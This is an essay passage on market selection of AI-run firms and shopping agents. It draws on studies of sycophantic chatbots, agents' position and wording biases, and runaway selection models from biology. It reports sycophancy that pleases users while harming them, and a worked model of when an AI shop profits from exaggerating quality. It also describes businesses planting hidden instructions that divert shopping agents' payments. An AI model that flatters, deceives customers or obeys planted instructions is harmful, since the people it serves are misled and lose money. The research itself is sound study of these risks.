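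The other chatbot disapproved of the user, so part of this preference may be a dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels and in random order. About 55 percent wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot, whereas a third would have picked it by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

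Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report more encouraging results. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. An ordinary chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a participant's first inclination than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their first inclination on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite.

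When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, with weaker evidence that participants were less keen to use it again. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

The three studies are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Cheng and Ibrahim compared flattering chatbots with ones that flattered very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann added more flattery to an ordinary chatbot that already flattered users. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level that users like best. People may also want different things in different situations, such as comfort after a quarrel and sound information before an investment.

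If this is right, users' choices will limit how sycophantic AI systems become. But the limit depends on what users enjoy, and for personal advice it could be well above the level that is good for them.

### When disappointment corrects the market

A firm that attracts customers but doesn't serve them well should eventually lose them, because people who feel cheated stop buying and warn others. Cleaner fish face the same pressure from client fish that can go elsewhere.

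How much protection this gives customers depends on when they find out. Suppose that an AI-run shop can earn an extra *g* dollars on a customer's first purchase by exaggerating a product's quality. A satisfied customer would return *n* times, and the shop would earn *m* dollars each time. If a share *d* of customers discover the exaggeration right away and never come back, exaggerating is profitable when

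*g* > *d* × *n* × *m*

If *g* is $5, *n* is 10 and *m* is $2, the shop loses $20 for every customer who finds out, so exaggerating is profitable only if fewer than a quarter do. But if every customer finds out only after making eight of the ten later purchases, the shop loses $4 per customer from the last two purchases and still comes out $1 ahead.

Reviews make exaggeration more expensive. If each customer who found out right away also put off another customer worth $20, the shop would lose $40 each time, and exaggerating would be profitable only if fewer than one in eight customers found out. Fines and lawsuits add to the cost. El and Zou note that American law bans deceptive sales practices and an invented claim about silicone could well be illegal.

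The GPT-4o update fits this account because users could notice the flattery in their first conversation and post examples publicly. OpenAI responded within days. The risk of losing users and its reputation may have been enough to prompt this response.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how experience can correct a choice or fail to. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate data on user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than usual.

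The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on what the AI wrote. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and immediately regretted it. One common complaint was "it wasn't me". Approval did not fall in this way among users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. Most of them kept believing, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships.

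People who sent a bad message could see the reply, but people with a false belief often had nothing to show them their mistake. Each group had only about 50 instances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Repeated use may not help customers notice a harm that appears elsewhere in their lives. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A customer in this position might well blame their friends and keep paying for the chatbot.

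Firms that can easily change their names may escape their reputations. Disappointed customers may leave a firm and later buy from it under its new name, without realising it is the same firm.

Customers who are happy with a firm have little reason to punish it for harming outsiders. When flattery makes a customer less willing to apologise after a quarrel, for example, much of the harm falls on the other person, who may not be a customer of the firm.

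Liability can cover some of these cases, because strangers can sue a firm without having bought anything from it. But they have to trace the harm to the firm, and the law has to recognise that kind of harm. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a currently unregulated harm. They doubt that market forces alone will reduce its effects, and suggest that regulators could require developers to test models for it before release.

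The companies that supply AI models can also limit how they are tuned. OpenAI's tuning service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to tune GPT-4o-mini for it. They found no comparable restrictions on tuning models for sales or social media engagement.

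## When AI agents do the choosing

A customer who leaves the shopping to an AI system still supplies the money but no longer picks the firm. A shopping agent is an AI system that compares offers and buys on someone's behalf, and delegating to one takes four steps:

1. A person states a wish, such as a good fitness watch for under $150.
2. The agent fills in what the person left unsaid, such as how much a better rating is worth or whether the seller's conduct matters. It may ask a question or two first.
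3. It searches for offers and compares them.
4. It buys one.

Preference drift can arise at the second step. Many watches fit the request, so the agent's guesses determine which firm gets the sale, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

In the earlier example, candour spread only if more than 30 percent of spending was behind it. Suppose the people who favour candour direct 40 percent of spending, but half of that money goes through agents that ignore candour because nobody told them about it. The share behind candour drops to 20 percent, and candid firms start to lose ground.

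Agents could narrow the market even if they guessed users' preferences well. If 60 percent of people prefer a plain-spoken firm and 40 percent prefer a funny one, an agent that buys for the typical person will send everyone who doesn't mention humour to the plain-spoken firm.

An agent's questions can also steer a purchase, because people tend to mention what they are asked about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this form of influence. It also describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, using eBooks randomly chosen as sponsored. People chose these books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they were only placed prominently in search results. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant evidence that those who had talked to the chatbot valued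 their books less.

An agent can depart from its customer's wishes through error, bias or a preference of its own. In an error, it misses an option that is better by the customer's standard, such as the same product at a lower price. In a bias, its choice changes because of something no customer cares about, such as a product's place on the page. A stable non-human preference would be a liking for some feature that persists across models and page layouts, and people wouldn't share that liking.

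When AI agents make errors that affect all firms alike, the errors only weaken selection. If a fifth of purchases were random, a candid firm would still get about four fifths of the growth that candour brings. If agents are biased toward a certain position or wording, sales go to whoever controls it. A stable preference could change firms the most in the long run, because it would push them in the same direction year after year.

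### One shop, three shoppers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for AI agents. Each page showed eight products of one kind in two rows of four, with their prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent got a picture of the page and had to choose a good product for someone who had given no requirements, using its judgement about what would suit a typical person. The experiment therefore mainly tests what an agent assumes people want when they haven't said.

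In the first part, only the positions of the products changed between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If everyone delegated to a single model, replacing that model could nearly double the watch's sales or cut them almost in half.

The experiment included no human shoppers, so it cannot show which agent's default was closest to human taste. But at least one of the two figures, 45 percent and 25 percent, must differ from what people would have chosen.

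### Errors are getting rarer

Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents explicit instructions, such as a budget, a colour or a brand, that only one product on the page could satisfy. The newest models made almost no mistakes. This is the best evidence that agents can serve human preferences, at least when people state them.

The agents did worse when they had to notice a small advantage themselves. In one test, the products were identical except that one cost 1 percent less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 percent, but the newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price only about 9 percent of the time. In another, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest. GPT-4.1 overlooked it in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29 percent. The agents sometimes dismissed a lower price as a display error or a temporary discount.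 They made far fewer mistakes when the differences in price or rating were larger.

A customer loses little by paying 1 percent too much, but AI agents, like female túngara frogs, would not always reward firms for each small improvement.

Searching among many firms is harder. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market at Microsoft with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents could contact the agents of 300 businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and certain extras, such as outdoor seating, and gained

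*V* × *F* − *P*

from a purchase, where *V* is the value of having the whole request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. *V* was twice the average price of the items. A customer who wanted a $10 meal would therefore gain $10 by getting it at that price, and would lose $10 by paying the same for a meal that missed one requirement.

When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this.

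Most of the models in this market contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They therefore did not use software's ability to compare far more firms than a person has time for, which might have made choosers more demanding.

These models are now old, and Allouah and colleagues found that newer releases made fewer mistakes, so current agents probably do better on both kinds of test.

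### Position and order

To measure bias, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of inferring what choosers value from what they pick. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, made up of contributions from its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and general appeal, and assumes that

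probability of choosing *j* = exp(*U*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products)

A coefficient of *b* for some feature means that having the feature multiplies the product's odds of selection by exp(*b*). The odds are the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it does not. For the top row, compared with the bottom row, the results were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
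|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Odds multiplied by about | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row rises to about | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Price increase that the better row would offset | 113% | 91% | 17% |

With two of the three models, a firm that moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right.

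An "Overall Pick" tag also had a large effect, raising a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the same 10 percent chance to 8 or 9 percent. Discounting an advertisement is reasonable, and an endorsement from the shop may carry some information, so these responses are not biases in the same sense as a preference for the top row.

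The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a picture. Instructions seem to give agents a preference more easily than they remove a bias. Telling the agents to disregard position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1, and only reduced Gemini's top-row coefficient from 0.66 to 0.42. When the agents were also told to prioritize price, a 10 percent price cut raised the odds that Claude would pick a product by 81 percent, up from about 20 percent, though some position bias remained.

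During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.07. The official version favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.59, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 1.8. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which their developers had not replaced, behaved much the same in August and September 2025.

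An update like this suddenly changes the demand firms face, though no customer asked for the change. Such changes are also too erratic to select for any particular trait. A firm cannot become better suited to the bottom row, and even if it could, the next update might favour the top row.

Position matters much less when a question has a correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the answer choices changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only about 0.1 percentage points. Choosing a watch for a stranger has no correct answer, so position probably has more influence there. But position does more than break ties, since being in the top row could outweigh a doubled price.

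More recent work suggests that the bias depends partly on reasoning effort, or how much computation the model does before answering. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position effects were concentrated at lower effort. Higher effort reduced the disadvantage of being in the middle of a list for every model that had shown one. Wadi and Ma suggest that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement once people delegate the search. If so, firms could expect fairer treatment from agents that run at higher effort.

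Current models still differ in other biases. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. The effect was about 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and indistinguishable from zero for Claude Opus 5. These agents were searching for information, so the results may not apply to shopping, but they make it unlikely that newer models have all become unbiased.

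The order of search results had little effect on the agents in Microsoft's market, at least with the more capable models, but every model strongly favoured the first business to make an offer. The agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and the third in hardly any, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a slow one. A customer loses nothing by this if all the offers are equally good, but firms would learn that replying first wins customers and would have little reason to make better offers.

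That outcome resembles the bad equilibrium in Noë and Hammerstein's model, which can arise when partners are hard to compare. Bansal and colleagues' agents could have compared offers just by waiting for them, so easy comparison may not be enough to make participants in a market choosy.

### Firms that learn what agents buy

Allouah and colleagues tested how easily a seller could profit from the agents' preferences. They picked one product in each category and had a second AI agent, acting for the seller, rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. This agent was given the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products. The researchers then reran the same 200 trials.

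On average, the rewritten products gained between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of market share, depending on which model was buying. The gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of cases, but some of those gains were very large. One mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer after the seller's agent called it "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front of its title. With the same title, the mousepad gained 5 points with Claude and no significant amount with Gemini.

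The mousepad itself had not changed. This is a case of sensory exploitation, though it need not be harmful, since a clearer title can help a buyer and people respond to titles too. Because the models responded differently, the seller would need to know which model its customers' agents used.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth in money. They showed an agent two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to the description of one. Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with seven models, mostly older ones, six cues each won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, but the price premiums needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

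Some of the sentences could be informative. If 10,000 customers did choose a product, that is a reason to trust it. But one of the largest premiums went to a product described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers, over a rival described as returned by 1 out of 10. Both descriptions state the same fact, so the premium was pure bias.

Agents' resistance to outright manipulation varied more. In Microsoft's market, some businesses claimed false awards, invented reviews, frightened customers about their competitors or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models to the manipulative business. Developers can therefore correct at least some of these weaknesses, but customers may not know whether their own agent's developer has done so.

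The shop that displays the products can also learn to exploit agents. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated one platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error what made them money. The shopping agent in the simulation was an equation with biases based on measurements like those from Allouah's shop, not a live model. Affonso compared consumers' average gain, defined as the quality of what they bought minus its price, with a fair market in which the platform ranked products by quality:

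- When only the platform learned, the gain fell by 27 percent, because the platform began to rank products by how much sellers paid.
- When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10 percent, because better sellers had higher margins and could afford to put more effort into their descriptions.
- When both learned, it fell by 37 percent, although they never communicated.

Sellers' tactics hurt consumers only when the platform ranked entirely by payment and ignored quality. Position bias caused most of the harm. When Affonso removed it but still let sellers manipulate their descriptions, consumers were better off than in the fair market. The exact percentages depend on the strength of the biases in the equation, and Wadi and Ma's results suggest that those biases may now be too strong to describe agents that reason carefully.

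Affonso's argument about uniformity doesn't depend on the percentages. People differ in what sways them, so a given trick works on only some customers. But millions of people may use the same agent, and a trick that works on that agent affects all of them at once. Selection by agents could therefore be both stronger and easier to manipulate than selection by a varied crowd of people.

### A taste for model-written text

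*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best candidate for a stable non-human preference. The researchers collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models describe the same items. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of facts, so that the model writing the new version had the same information but not the original prose. Other models, or the same one, then chose between the two descriptions of each item. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to limit the effect of position.

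When GPT-4 had written the new descriptions, the results were:

| Item | Models chose the model-written version | People chose the model-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For products, people leaned toward the human-written text, which suggests that the models did not prefer model-written text simply because it was better. Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a familiar kind of prose leads a model to rate whatever the prose describes more highly.

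The human side of the comparison is weak because only 13 research assistants took part, with 6 for each kind of item. Models and people showed practically no difference for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain how strong the preference is in current models.

A model might prefer only its own prose, in which case a firm would have to write differently for every agent. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data, in which the same five models had served as writers and choosers. He estimated how much the models favoured their own text beyond what the writer's quality and the chooser's general leaning would predict. This extra preference was about 2 percentage points and could easily be zero; he estimates that he would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points. By comparison, all five models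 chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time.

Żatuchin also found that many choices depended on the order of the descriptions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and in the runs with the relevant records, a model picked the same position both times for a median of 40 percent of items. Such choices pull the totals toward 50 percent, so the models' preference for model-written text may be stronger than the totals suggest.

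Newer models may somewhat favour their own developer's products in other tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same work by two coding agents, one running on each model. The judges disagreed in 23 percent of comparisons. Each preferred the agent from its own family in 18 percent of all comparisons and the other agent in 5 percent. But both judges favoured the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so this preference mattered mainly in close cases.

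Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people have to pay for a language model's help with their writing or lose business. An AI-run firm would hardly be affected, since it already writes with a language model. A shop whose owner writes the product descriptions would be at a disadvantage with AI agents, even if human customers preferred the owner's version.

The preference might stop selecting among firms quite soon, though, because model-written prose is so easy to imitate, and no firm gains an advantage from it once every firm uses it. By then the market would have lost human-written descriptions, and perhaps some firms that were slow to give them up. A non-human preference for something expensive would do more lasting damage, since it would keep drawing money away from traits that people like, but none of these experiments has found one.

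### Applicants and investments

Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on studies of hiring, such as one in which Swedish employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. AI systems that screen people may likewise respond to something other than merit. Buecheler and colleagues describe a made-up admissions task in which GPT-4 admitted 78 percent of candidates when the prompt asked which ones to reject and 37.5 percent when it asked which ones to admit, a difference in wording that probably meant nothing to whoever wrote the prompt.

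With investments, the danger may be that models exaggerate human preferences rather than replace them. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research concluding that language models reinforce private investors' biases and make their portfolios riskier. An investor who likes fashionable companies might then put even more money into them, and AI-run firms would gain by being fashionable.

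An investor who asks an agent for the best return has stated a complete goal, so an obedient agent will ignore how a firm treats its customers unless that affects profit. Some investors would have cared about the firm's treatment of customers if they had looked at the firm themselves. Socially conscious investors probably already have little influence on large firms, and delegation could reduce it further even if the agent makes no errors and is unbiased.

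### How human the choosing stays

Agents resemble people in many ways, presumably because they learn from human text. In Allouah's shop, they preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. A 1 percent price increase reduced a product's sales by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent, broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. Agents also respond to persuasion techniques that work on people. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of 126,000 conversations in which such techniques, including appeals to authority, increased three leading models' compliance with requests from 35 to 51 percent.

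But an AI agent can share people's weaknesses without sharing their preferences, and it resembles them only to a point. On a benchmark built from 31,865 real shopping sessions, which Buecheler and colleagues also cite, the best model without special training correctly predicted the shopper's next action only 12 percent of the time. Models also made more purchases than the real shoppers. Predicting someone's next click is difficult for anyone, so the low score is weaker evidence than the extra purchases, which suggest that models buy too readily.

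The argument that humans remain the choosers is strongest where people state what they want. Agents follow explicit instructions almost perfectly, put more weight on price when told to, and make fewer errors with each generation. The argument is weakest for agents' defaults, which can change overnight with an update and which instructions only partly override. Defaults also differ between models, so apart from a shared preference for model-written text, most of what these experiments found is better described as several inconsistent biases than as one nonhuman taste.

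This works against the traits that people would most like to preserve. A shopper can easily state a budget, but few would think to ask for a firm that is funny or kind to its suppliers. Those traits used to influence choices because people came across them while dealing with firms. If an agent handles the search, the questions and the complaints, the customer never experiences the firm's humor and so can't reward it. Selection would then shift toward traits that are easy to put into a request, even if the agent did everything it was told.

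People could counter this by telling their agents more about what they value, or by letting them learn from past choices. A shopping agent is also a partner that its customer can leave, so competition might favour agents whose defaults match what people want. But customers would need to know the defaults, and a person who gets a decent watch rarely finds out which watch another agent would have bought. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and endorsements, so that customers could compare agents before choosing one.

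## When preferences and traits reinforce each other

In the examples so far, preferences changed traits without being changed in return. People who liked candour made candid firms grow, but their liking for candour stayed the same. In Fisher's runaway account of mate choice, the preference and the trait strengthen each other. Females who like long tails tend to mate with long-tailed males, so whatever spreads long tails also spreads the preference for them.

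The process depends on a preference–trait covariance, which means that carriers of a preference also tend to carry or pass on the preferred trait. If markets for AI-run firms had such a link, a small chance preference could lead to firms that nobody would have asked for. Without some feedback of this kind, choosers should get roughly what they reward.

### Fisher's process in equations

Fisher described the process only in words. Lande (1981) put it into equations in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, and a year later Mark Kirkpatrick found similar equilibria in a model with one gene for the trait and one for the preference. But Mead and Arnold (2004) point out in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that two-gene models cannot produce runaway. Runaway is possible in Lande's model, where many genes affect each trait.

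Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, restate the assumptions that males contribute only genes and that every surviving female mates. A female's preference therefore does not affect how many young she has.

Let *z* be the average tail length, θ the length at which males survive best, and *y* the average strength of females' preference for longer tails. Natural selection pulls tails back toward θ with a strength α. If females always favour the longer tail, the net selection on tails is

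β = *y* − α(*z* − θ)

In each generation the two averages change by

Δ*z* = ½*G*β

Δ*y* = ½*B*β

Here *G* is the genetic variance of tail length, which measures how much males differ in the genes that affect it. *B* is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference. The factor of one half appears because only males grow the tail and only females exercise the preference. Selection does not act on the preference directly, so the preference changes only through its covariance with tail length.

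Mead and Arnold explain how a biologist could measure this link. The biologist breeds a series of males and plots the average preference of each male's daughters against the average ornament (here, tail length) of his sons. The slope of the line through the points is *B*/*G*, the amount of preference that comes with each extra centimetre of tail.

Evolution stops when β is zero, which happens wherever

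*y* = α(*z* − θ)

This is a whole line of equilibria. For any tail length, however impractical, some strength of preference will hold it in place.

Whether a population near the line returns to it depends on what happens to β. After one generation, the preference has changed by ½*B*β and the pull of natural selection by α × ½*G*β, so the new value of β is

β × [1 + ½(*B* − α*G*)]

If *B*/*G* is less than α, β shrinks and the population settles on the line. If *B*/*G* is greater than α, β grows every generation and the population moves away from the line at increasing speed.

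Suppose that males survive best with 10-centimetre tails, α is 0.2 and *G* is 1. Females are indifferent at first, and then by chance acquire an average preference of 0.4. (These numbers are invented, and they make evolution faster than it would usually be.) What follows depends on *B*:

| Covariance *B* | Change in β per generation | Tail after 20 generations | Tail after 50 generations | Final length |
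|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by 10% | 11.8 cm | 12.0 cm | 12 cm |
| 0.1 | Falls by 5% | 12.6 cm | 13.7 cm | 14 cm |
| 0.3 | Rises by 5% | 16.6 cm | 51.9 cm | No limit in the model |

Without covariance, choice still lengthens the tail by 2 centimetres, and a weak covariance doubles that. When *B* is 0.3, the preference grows from 0.4 to about 13 in fifty generations. Real tails would stop growing once their length reduced survival more than the model assumes. If the chance preference had been for shorter tails, the same process would have shrunk them.

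Runaway is also less likely when females have a fixed ideal, such as a 15-centimetre tail, than when they want a male somewhat above the current average, whatever it is. If *y* now stands for the ideal length, Lande and Arnold's condition for runaway becomes *B*/*G* > α + 1, where α also depends on how much females tolerate departures from the ideal. The ideal would have to rise by more than a centimetre for every centimetre that tails grew. The extra 1 does not appear in the condition when the preference is relative to the average. By the same reasoning, customers who want a reply within a minute are less likely to start a runaway than customers who always want the fastest firm.

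Runaway may be unusual even among animals. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences* says that the genetic correlation is more likely to be weak, in which case populations settle on the line of equilibria. Mead and Arnold also think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values. But they found that runaway was possible in every type of model they reviewed, including those in which the ornament reveals good genes, so an ornament can start as useful information and still run away. Selection on the preference itself, for instance because choosing reduces the chooser's fitness, can shrink the line to a single point, although this does not always prevent runaway.

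### Why a customer is not a parent

Redouan Bshary and Ronald Noë doubt that Fisher's covariance exists in markets outside mating. In a 2003 chapter on cleaner fish, also titled *Biological markets*, they call it "unlikely to occur under market selection", especially when the trading partners belong to different species. A client fish that finds a good cleaner gets rid of its parasites, but its young will not be good cleaners, so its choice does not link the genes for the preference to the genes for the trait.

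Customers and firms are in much the same position. A customer who likes witty firms may have children who like wit, but does not produce the firms. This is the row of the table where *B* is zero. The trait changes until its disadvantages balance the preference, then stops. Under Bshary and Noë's objection, partner choice can therefore still have plenty of influence, but it lacks the feedback that would carry a trait far beyond its starting point.

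Economist Tyler Cowen's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026) gives a related example of women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. The cads are bad for these women, but the women's sons may sleep around too and give them many grandchildren. This can spread the women's genes, including those behind the preference.

Cowen sees nothing comparable when people buy AI models. A purchase helps a model spread by bringing the developer revenue, influencing other buyers and helping to finance infrastructure around the model. But he expects customers to buy the next version only if the last one pleased them. They have no sons through whom they could benefit from a bad choice. He concludes that selection pressures on AI models are "relatively benign", with incentives toward both usefulness and sycophancy.

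Cowen's argument works better against runaway selection than as a general reassurance, because a trait can be harmful without running away. The experiments on sycophantic chatbots found that users can be pleased with flattery that harms them. Pleased customers may also not notice harm to other people. Cowen writes about models rather than firms, although customers reward firms in much the same way.

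He makes an exception for military buyers, who may want models that are good at killing people. He thinks armed forces also value extreme obedience, beyond what efficacy requires, so their spending would favour obedient models. Since some orders are bad, he thinks the main danger comes from evil or deeply mistaken humans, not from the models' tendencies. He suggests that a larger consumer sector might be a relatively benevolent counterweight.

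This exception concerns who has the buying power, and it would hold even without feedback between preferences and traits. Its reach depends on whether developers keep military and consumer models apart. If one model served both markets, military money could also shape the systems that ordinary customers deal with. Developers might still train the military and consumer versions to behave differently, so this is possible but doesn't follow from Cowen's argument.

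### Good partners who find each other

Randolph Nesse offered a reply to the covariance objection in 2007. People prefer partners who have valuable things to give and who give them selectively to those close to them. Such partners are in demand and can be choosy too, so good partners tend to pair with each other. Attractive traits and the preference for them then occur together even without mating.

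Nesse argued that this covariance benefits both the trait and the preference, and that the resulting runaway could have shaped human altruism, empathy and moral capacities. Like a peacock's tail, such traits could become extreme enough to harm their owner in other ways, for example by making it harder to accumulate resources. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* adopts the idea and lists partner choice as one of several areas in which human social evolution may have reinforced itself. By 2016 Nesse more cautiously called the selection "possibly runaway".

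Nesse's reply is incomplete, because traits and preferences can covary among individuals without being inherited together. A generous person might be choosy only because many people want to be their friend, and their children could inherit the generosity without the choosiness. Nesse was also writing about humans choosing humans, where everyone is both a chooser and a candidate. He didn't address the harder case of partners from different species, which resembles customers and firms.

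Pairing good partners with each other can even stop a runaway. Geoffroy and colleagues modelled competition to be chosen as a cooperative partner and found that, if individuals could not adjust their choosiness to their own level of cooperation, they kept outbidding each other until they were no better off than if nobody had cooperated. When they could, they competed for the best partnership instead. As the penalty for changing partners approached zero in the model, cooperation evolved to the level that was best for everyone.

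Nesse's argument probably applies better to firms that trade with each other than to firms and their customers. An AI-run firm's instructions can cover both how to treat partners and which partners to prefer, and a new branch that receives a copy inherits both. If firms that kept their promises also preferred suppliers that did so, and the firms and suppliers both grew as a result, the preference and the trait would spread together. This is an inference from how software is copied, and nobody has measured such a covariance. People would not necessarily share the firms' preferences.

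### Runaway without covariance

Bailey and Kölliker (2019), in *Social runaway*, offer a stronger reply. They model two traits. One is a "badge", meaning any feature that gets others to give, such as a chick's begging call. The other is the tendency to donate. An individual's donation depends partly on its own genes and partly on the partner it meets:

donation = inherited tendency + ψ × partner's badge + other influences

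The interaction coefficient ψ (psi) measures how much an individual's donation changes when its partner's badge is one unit larger. It lies between −1 and 1. Donors ignore the badge if ψ is zero and give less to partners with larger badges if it is negative.

When ψ is positive and badges get larger, everyone gives more, even if the genes for giving have not changed at all. The larger donations make large badges more profitable, so badges grow further. Bailey and Kölliker find that this becomes a runaway when

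ψ + *C*/*V* > 2*c*/*a*

where *C* is the genetic covariance between donation and badge, *V* is the genetic variance of badges, *c* is how steeply the cost of a badge rises with its size, and *a* is how strongly donations raise the fitness of an individual with a large badge. *C*/*V* has the same role as *B*/*G* in Lande's model. The new term is ψ, and if it is large enough, *C* can be zero.

In one example, Bailey and Kölliker set *c* to 0.1 and *a* to 0.3. Without any covariance, ψ must exceed about 0.67. In another, *C* is 0.15 and *V* is 0.4, which lowers the requirement to about 0.29. These figures assume that small donations do the donor almost no harm. If the harm rises steeply from the start, runaway becomes less likely.

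The same reasoning applies to mate choice. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, model a female's preference as depending on the males she has met. Female field crickets, for example, become choosier after hearing more attractive songs. In the tail example, if *B* is zero but each extra centimetre of average tail raises females' preference by 0.3, tails grow exactly as they did when *B* was 0.3, and reach 51.9 centimetres after fifty generations.

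This could explain why several studies, including ones on jungle fowl and collared flycatchers, have found less genetic covariance than Fisher's theory predicts, or none. But a lack of covariance does not show that runaway happened by the other route.

Bailey and Kölliker cite measurements of ψ ranging from −0.96 to 0.93 in guppies and from 0.18 to 0.54 among inbred lines of one fruit fly species. These values show that individuals can respond strongly to each other, but they come from other traits in other settings, so they don't show that donations and badges usually satisfy the criterion. The model also treats ψ as fixed, but a real donor might respond strongly to the first few increases in a badge and then stop caring.

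Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, show that fights can also produce runaway evolution. In their model, males adjust their aggression to the size of a rival's signal relative to their own, and both signals and bodies can keep growing if larger signals honestly indicate larger bodies. They argue that this process and runaway mate choice both involve a social source of selection that itself evolves. Such a source can arise from Fisher's covariance or from individuals responding to others.

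This removes much of the covariance objection for firms, because customers and firms do not have to share descendants. Customers' preferences only have to strengthen enough, as the firms they deal with change, to overcome the cost of the trait.

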